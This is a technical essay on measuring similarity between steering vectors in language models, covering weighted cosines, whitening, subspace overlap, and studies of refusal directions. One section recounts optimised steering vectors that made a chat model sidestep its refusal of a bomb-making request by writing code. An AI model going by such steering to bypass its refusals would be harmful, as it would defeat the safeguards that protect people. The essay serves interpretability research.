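### Agreement inside and outside a subspace

Suppose S is a subspace that matters for the output, and P is the projection onto it. The dot product of two vectors splits into a part inside S and a part outside, because the inside part of one vector is perpendicular to the outside part of the other. Dividing by the lengths gives

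cos(u, v) = √(e_u e_v) · cos_inside + √((1 − e_u)(1 − e_v)) · cos_outside

where e_u and e_v are the vectors' energy fractions in S, and the two cosines on the right compare the projections and the remainders.

Gao and colleagues' results on multiple-choice letters provide a check on the identity. Their steering vector had 15.4% of its energy in the sensitive subspace, and its projection onto that subspace had a cosine of 0.845 with the average gradient, which lies almost entirely inside the subspace. The identity predicts a full cosine of √0.154 × 0.845 ≈ 0.33, and the measured value was 0.329. These figures are averages over models, so an exact match wasn't guaranteed. The full cosine is low even though the two vectors agree closely in the few directions that moved the letters.

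The weights are very unequal for ordinary steering vectors. If two vectors each have 4% of their energy in S, the rough estimate for difference-in-means vectors in Llama, their cosine is 0.04 when they agree perfectly inside S and are perpendicular outside it, and 0.92 when they point in opposite directions inside S and the same direction outside it. Any plain cosine between −0.92 and 0.92 is compatible with any cosine inside S from −1 to 1.

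This makes a common use of cosines doubtful. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) measures how much steering towards one value leaks into another by the cosine between their vectors, so a cosine of 0.7 counts as a 70% leak. Geometrically, a unit step along one vector moves the activation by 0.7 along the other. But if each vector has 4% of its energy in S, a cosine of 0.73 between their components outside S would give an overall cosine of 0.7 even if their components inside S were orthogonal. To first order, the two vectors would then have unrelated effects on the output.

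### Why the plain cosine depends on coordinates

Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that a network's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary. If we multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by D's inverse, the network computes the same function, but the cosines between activations change unless D only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them.

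Cain tested this on two small image classifiers. In a handwritten-digit network, the change of coordinates shifted the cosine between two activations by 0.13 on average while every prediction stayed the same. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the average shift was 0.05. In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all distinct items) of 0.72. This corresponds to keeping about 8.4 of the ten neighbours, so about 16% changed, rather than the roughly 28% Cain reports.

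The argument applies less directly to a residual stream. LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide the stream by a measure of its ordinary length, which a general D would change. Rotations preserve length, but they also preserve cosines. We can change coordinates freely only after the final normalisation, where just the unembedding matrix W_U remains. In earlier layers a weaker claim still holds, that normalising by ordinary length doesn't make vectors of equal length have equal effects on the output.

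Researchers therefore have to choose when to count two steering vectors as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Versions of that claim differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

### The G-weighted cosine

Most alternatives to the plain cosine have the form

cos_M(v, w) = vᵀMw / √(vᵀMv · wᵀMw)

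and differ only in the matrix M. The plain cosine uses the identity matrix, and projecting onto a subspace first amounts to using M = P. A natural choice for steering is the sensitivity matrix, G = JᵀFJ. It doesn't require a cut-off, because each direction counts in proportion to its effect.

vᵀGw is the covariance of Jv and Jw over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability, so the G-weighted cosine is the correlation between the logit changes that the two vectors cause. It is 1 if the vectors raise and lower the plausible tokens in the same proportions, and −1 if they do the opposite. Shafran and Geva's alignment is the same correlation with a concept's list of tokens in place of Jw. One can compute the G-weighted cosine from Jv and Jw without constructing G. It also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because when v becomes Dv, J becomes JD⁻¹, and their product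 stays the same.

By the earlier derivation, two isotropic random directions typically have a G-weighted cosine of about 1/√PR, where PR is now that of G. With Shafran and Geva's median counts, this chance level is 0.15 for Llama, 0.18 for Mistral, 0.20 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen. In early layers, where they counted only 8 to 13 directions, it is around 0.3. A G-weighted cosine of 0.3 in those layers is no more than two random vectors would produce, although a plain cosine of 0.3 would look like overwhelming evidence of overlap. Covariance-matched directions have a different chance level, which depends on the PR of the product GC, so computing it requires both matrices.

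G also changes with context, so a comparison over many prompts needs an average. Averaging the cosines weights all contexts equally, whereas averaging G first gives more weight to contexts in which the output is very sensitive. Reporting the spread across contexts is useful in either case, since an average of zero could mean that the two vectors have unrelated effects in every context, or that their effects are similar in half the contexts and opposite in the rest.

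Wang and colleagues provide evidence that G contains information that the plain geometry lacks. They steered three models towards different verb forms, such as from "run" to "runs", once with the direction computed from G and once with the direction computed from the identity matrix. They adjusted both to achieve the same change in the verb form, then measured how much the probabilities of all other tokens had shifted. The median shift, measured by KL divergence, was larger with the identity matrix than with G: 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. G did better in 70% to 87% of cases. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers, and the figures for all three models cover only a single next token.

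Like other first-order measures, the G-weighted cosine may be misleading at the strengths that steering needs.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another choice in 2023, called the causal inner product. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to have perpendicular directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the freedom behind it. Let λ be the final activation and γ a token's row of W_U, so that the token's logit is λᵀγ. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀, one can replace them with

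γ′ = A(γ − γ₀) and λ′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

The new logit is λᵀγ − λᵀγ₀. The second term is the same for every token, so the softmax removes it and the probabilities don't change. So ordinary cosines in these spaces have no fixed meaning until someone chooses A.

Park and colleagues choose the A that gives the token vectors equal variance in every direction across the vocabulary. For two steering vectors at the last layer, this means using the covariance of W_U's rows as M. G at the last layer is also a covariance of W_U's rows, but weighted by the current token probabilities. The causal inner product is therefore the G-weighted inner product when all tokens are equally likely.

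It is convenient because it needs no prompts and gives the same result in every context. But it gives a lot of weight to tokens that have no chance of appearing. It also leaves out the later layers, so it can't compare vectors at the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, unless they first carry the vectors forward with the Jacobian.

### Covariance whitening

Whitening uses M = C⁻¹, the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then takes an ordinary cosine. Like G-weighting, it is unaffected by a change of coordinates, but it gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary least, whether or not the output is sensitive to them.

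The measures can differ widely. For example, suppose activations have variance 100 along the first of two coordinates and 1 along the second, and a unit step along one coordinate has ten times the effect of a unit step along the other. We can then compare the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1).

| Measure | Output more sensitive to second coordinate | Output more sensitive to first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
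| Plain cosine | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| After projection onto the high-variance direction | −1 | −1 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After projection onto the most sensitive direction | 1 | −1 |
| G-weighted cosine | 0.83 | −1.00 |

The whitened cosine matches the G-weighted cosine exactly when sensitivity is inversely related to variance. Quemy found roughly this relationship in GPT-2's final residual stream. When the output is more sensitive to the high-variance direction, the whitened cosine has the wrong sign.

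Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitening to explain why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. After such training, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter model. They computed a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning and another that separates refusal from compliance. They then measured the whitened cosine between the two, which removes correlations that arise only because activations vary more in some directions than in others. This cosine was negative at every layer from the 10th onwards in the smaller model and from the 4th onwards in the larger, with an average size of about 0.13.

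If whitening works as intended, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 and 0.017 in these models, so 0.13 is six to eight times the typical chance value. The consistent sign across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring layers share most of their content. A covariance matrix estimated from a limited sample is also least accurate for its smallest eigenvalues, which affect a whitened cosine most.

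The more serious problem is that the explanation depends on how activations move, and Zhu and colleagues measured that movement in the original coordinates. In the layers they considered most relevant to safety, training moved the larger model's activations away from refusal by 7.1 units on average. In the smaller model, the movement changed direction from layer to layer and averaged almost zero, even though the whitened cosine was negative in all those layers and the model became less safe. As the table shows, the whitened cosine between two vectors doesn't determine even the sign of their plain cosine.

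### Comparing subspaces by their principal angles

Researchers sometimes describe a behaviour by several directions instead of one vector, and they can then compare the subspaces these directions span using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses the average squared cosine of these angles as an overlap score. For subspaces of equal size, this is the average share of energy that a direction in one subspace has in the other, which is also the measure used to compare the leading eigenvectors of C and G. Because the cosines are squared, an overlap of 0.09 corresponds to a cosine of 0.3.

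Sharma and colleagues applied the score to five kinds of refusal, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and refusing to help with deception, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At first, nearly all pairs overlapped strongly because every kind of refusal involves the same decision to refuse or comply. After they removed two directions associated with that decision, the overlaps ranged from low to high.

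The remaining overlap predicted behaviour poorly. Deleting one category's subspace from the activations could affect another category weakly despite a high overlap, or strongly despite a low one. Often, deleting category A's subspace affected category B much more than deleting B's affected A. An overlap score can't represent this difference because it is the same whichever category is deleted. Effects tended to be larger when the deleted subspace was also close to the decision directions, which fits the view that overlap matters only in directions that influence the output.

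Two design choices may have weakened the connection. Sharma and colleagues calculated the overlap after removing the decision directions, but the subspaces they deleted still contained those directions. They also subtracted the average difference between paired prompts before applying PCA. That average is the steering vector, calculated by difference-in-means, so their subspaces describe how the differences vary around it and may not contain it.

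### How the choice of subspace inflates overlap

Projecting two unrelated vectors onto k equally important directions raises their typical cosine, ignoring the sign, to 1/√k. That is 0.25 for 16 directions, 0.5 for 4 and always 1 for a single direction. Gao and colleagues used 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, so their cosine of 0.845 is less striking than it would be in the full stream. Two random vectors in a four-dimensional subspace have a cosine at least that large about 7% of the time. Their argument relies more on the results of steering with the projected vector than on the cosine.

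The chance score for two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space is k/n. Sharma and colleagues used k = 2, which gives a chance score of 0.0005 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If the differences between prompts effectively occupy only 12 dimensions, as the 500 concept vectors do, the chance score is 0.17 for k = 2 and 0.5 for k = 6.

Computing the subspace from the vectors being compared can inflate their overlap. If a researcher applies PCA to ten unrelated steering vectors and keeps two components, all ten projections lie in one plane, where a typical cosine has magnitude 0.71. The researcher may then conclude that the behaviours share a mechanism. Using separate prompts to find the subspace avoids this. Passing random vectors through the same procedure shows how much overlap the procedure creates by itself.

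Shared training data can also make two steering vectors overlap, even without any projection. Suppose two difference-in-means vectors use the same neutral texts, and neither trait makes any real difference to the activations. The vectors are then a − c and b − c, where a, b and c are mean activations that differ only by noise. If the noise is equally large in each, the shared c gives the vectors an expected cosine of about 0.5.

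*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* measured a bias of this kind in a speech model. The researchers built emotion vectors from recordings of ten speakers, and about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same voices for both. To remove this bias, they built one vector from half of the speakers and the other from the remaining half.

The same division gives a practical upper limit for the cosines. The anger vectors from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.65 with each other, so anger's cosine of 0.60 with surprise is nearly as high as the data allow, though it would look moderate against a maximum of 1. Sadness was much more distinct, since its cosine with itself across the two halves exceeded its cosine with any other emotion by 0.58.

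### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors for writing code

The effective-subspace thesis implies that two vectors can have the same effect even if their plain cosine is zero. In an extreme case from 2024, a researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer questions in Python. It had been found by an optimisation method that looked for vectors of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, changed the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. The researcher then trained new vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, constraining each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

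More than 800 of the vectors made the model write code, or something resembling it. When asked for bomb-making instructions, which it would normally refuse to give, the model steered by these vectors defined a "Bomb" class. Later vectors mostly produced refusals or real attempts to answer, and the method could find no more after 1,558 vectors in a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The researcher trained the vectors on a single prompt, but they also worked on others.

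800 perpendicular directions can each lie partly in the same 25-dimensional subspace, though they can't all lie entirely within it. The energy fractions of a complete set of d perpendicular vectors in a k-dimensional subspace add up to exactly k, so those of 800 vectors add up to at most k. Their average is at most k/800, or about 3% for k = 25, compared with 1.2% for an isotropic random vector. Ordinary difference-in-means vectors seem to have only 2% to 4% of their energy in the sensitive subspace, so a 3% limit on the average still allows that subspace to be small and fixed.

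The vectors' lengths are also consistent with only a small part of each new vector being effective. Most of the new vectors had a length of about 20, nearly three times that of the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working and the model refused as usual. A vector of length 20 with 3% of its energy in the effective subspace has a component of length 3.5 there, half the length of the original vector.

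A stricter version of the explanation fits less well. Suppose code-writing depends on a single direction, and every vector works because it has the same component t along it. The squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so

800 × (t/20)² + (t/7)² ≤ 1

which means that t is at most 0.70. A vector of that length along the right direction should then be enough to make the model write code. The original vector, ten times longer, would have only 1% of its energy along that direction, which is surprisingly little for a vector optimised to have a large effect. (The optimisation rewarded any change at layer 16, though, not code in particular.)

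The researcher reported no test with random vectors, which would have been a useful control. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 20 typically has a component of 0.44 along any given direction, and about one in 18 would reach 0.70 with the right sign. If the single-direction account were correct, a noticeable minority of random vectors of that length should also produce code.

Averaging the vectors gives stronger evidence against this account. The average of the first 20 has the same component t as each of them, while the parts that differ largely cancel. If this account were right, the average should work at least as well, but the model refused. When the researcher multiplied the average by √20 to restore the usual length, the model wrote code again. The parts perpendicular to the supposed direction must therefore contribute something, if only through their length. Normalisation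 may explain this, because a long vector shrinks the prompt's own activation and with it whatever was causing the refusal. Activation plateaus may also explain it, if the activation has to move a certain distance before the model stops refusing.

The number 800 may also be due more to the method or the model than to code. The researcher also started from a vector that made the model talk like an alien and from one that made it pose science problems. Judging by the new vectors' lengths, the researcher concluded that each again led to about 800 that worked. If the count reflected how many separate ways the model represents a concept, one would expect it to differ between a common concept like code and a rare one like alien speech.

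A small fixed subspace could still account for the result if different vectors use different parts of it, or if the parts of the vectors outside it help only by adding length. The researcher published the vectors, so one could test this by computing the leading eigenvectors of G at layer 8, averaged over prompts, and steering separately with each vector's projection onto them and its residual. If 25 directions are enough, the projections should produce code at their own length of about 3.5, or after rescaling to 20 if length matters too. The residuals, which would be almost as long as the original vectors, should not produce code.
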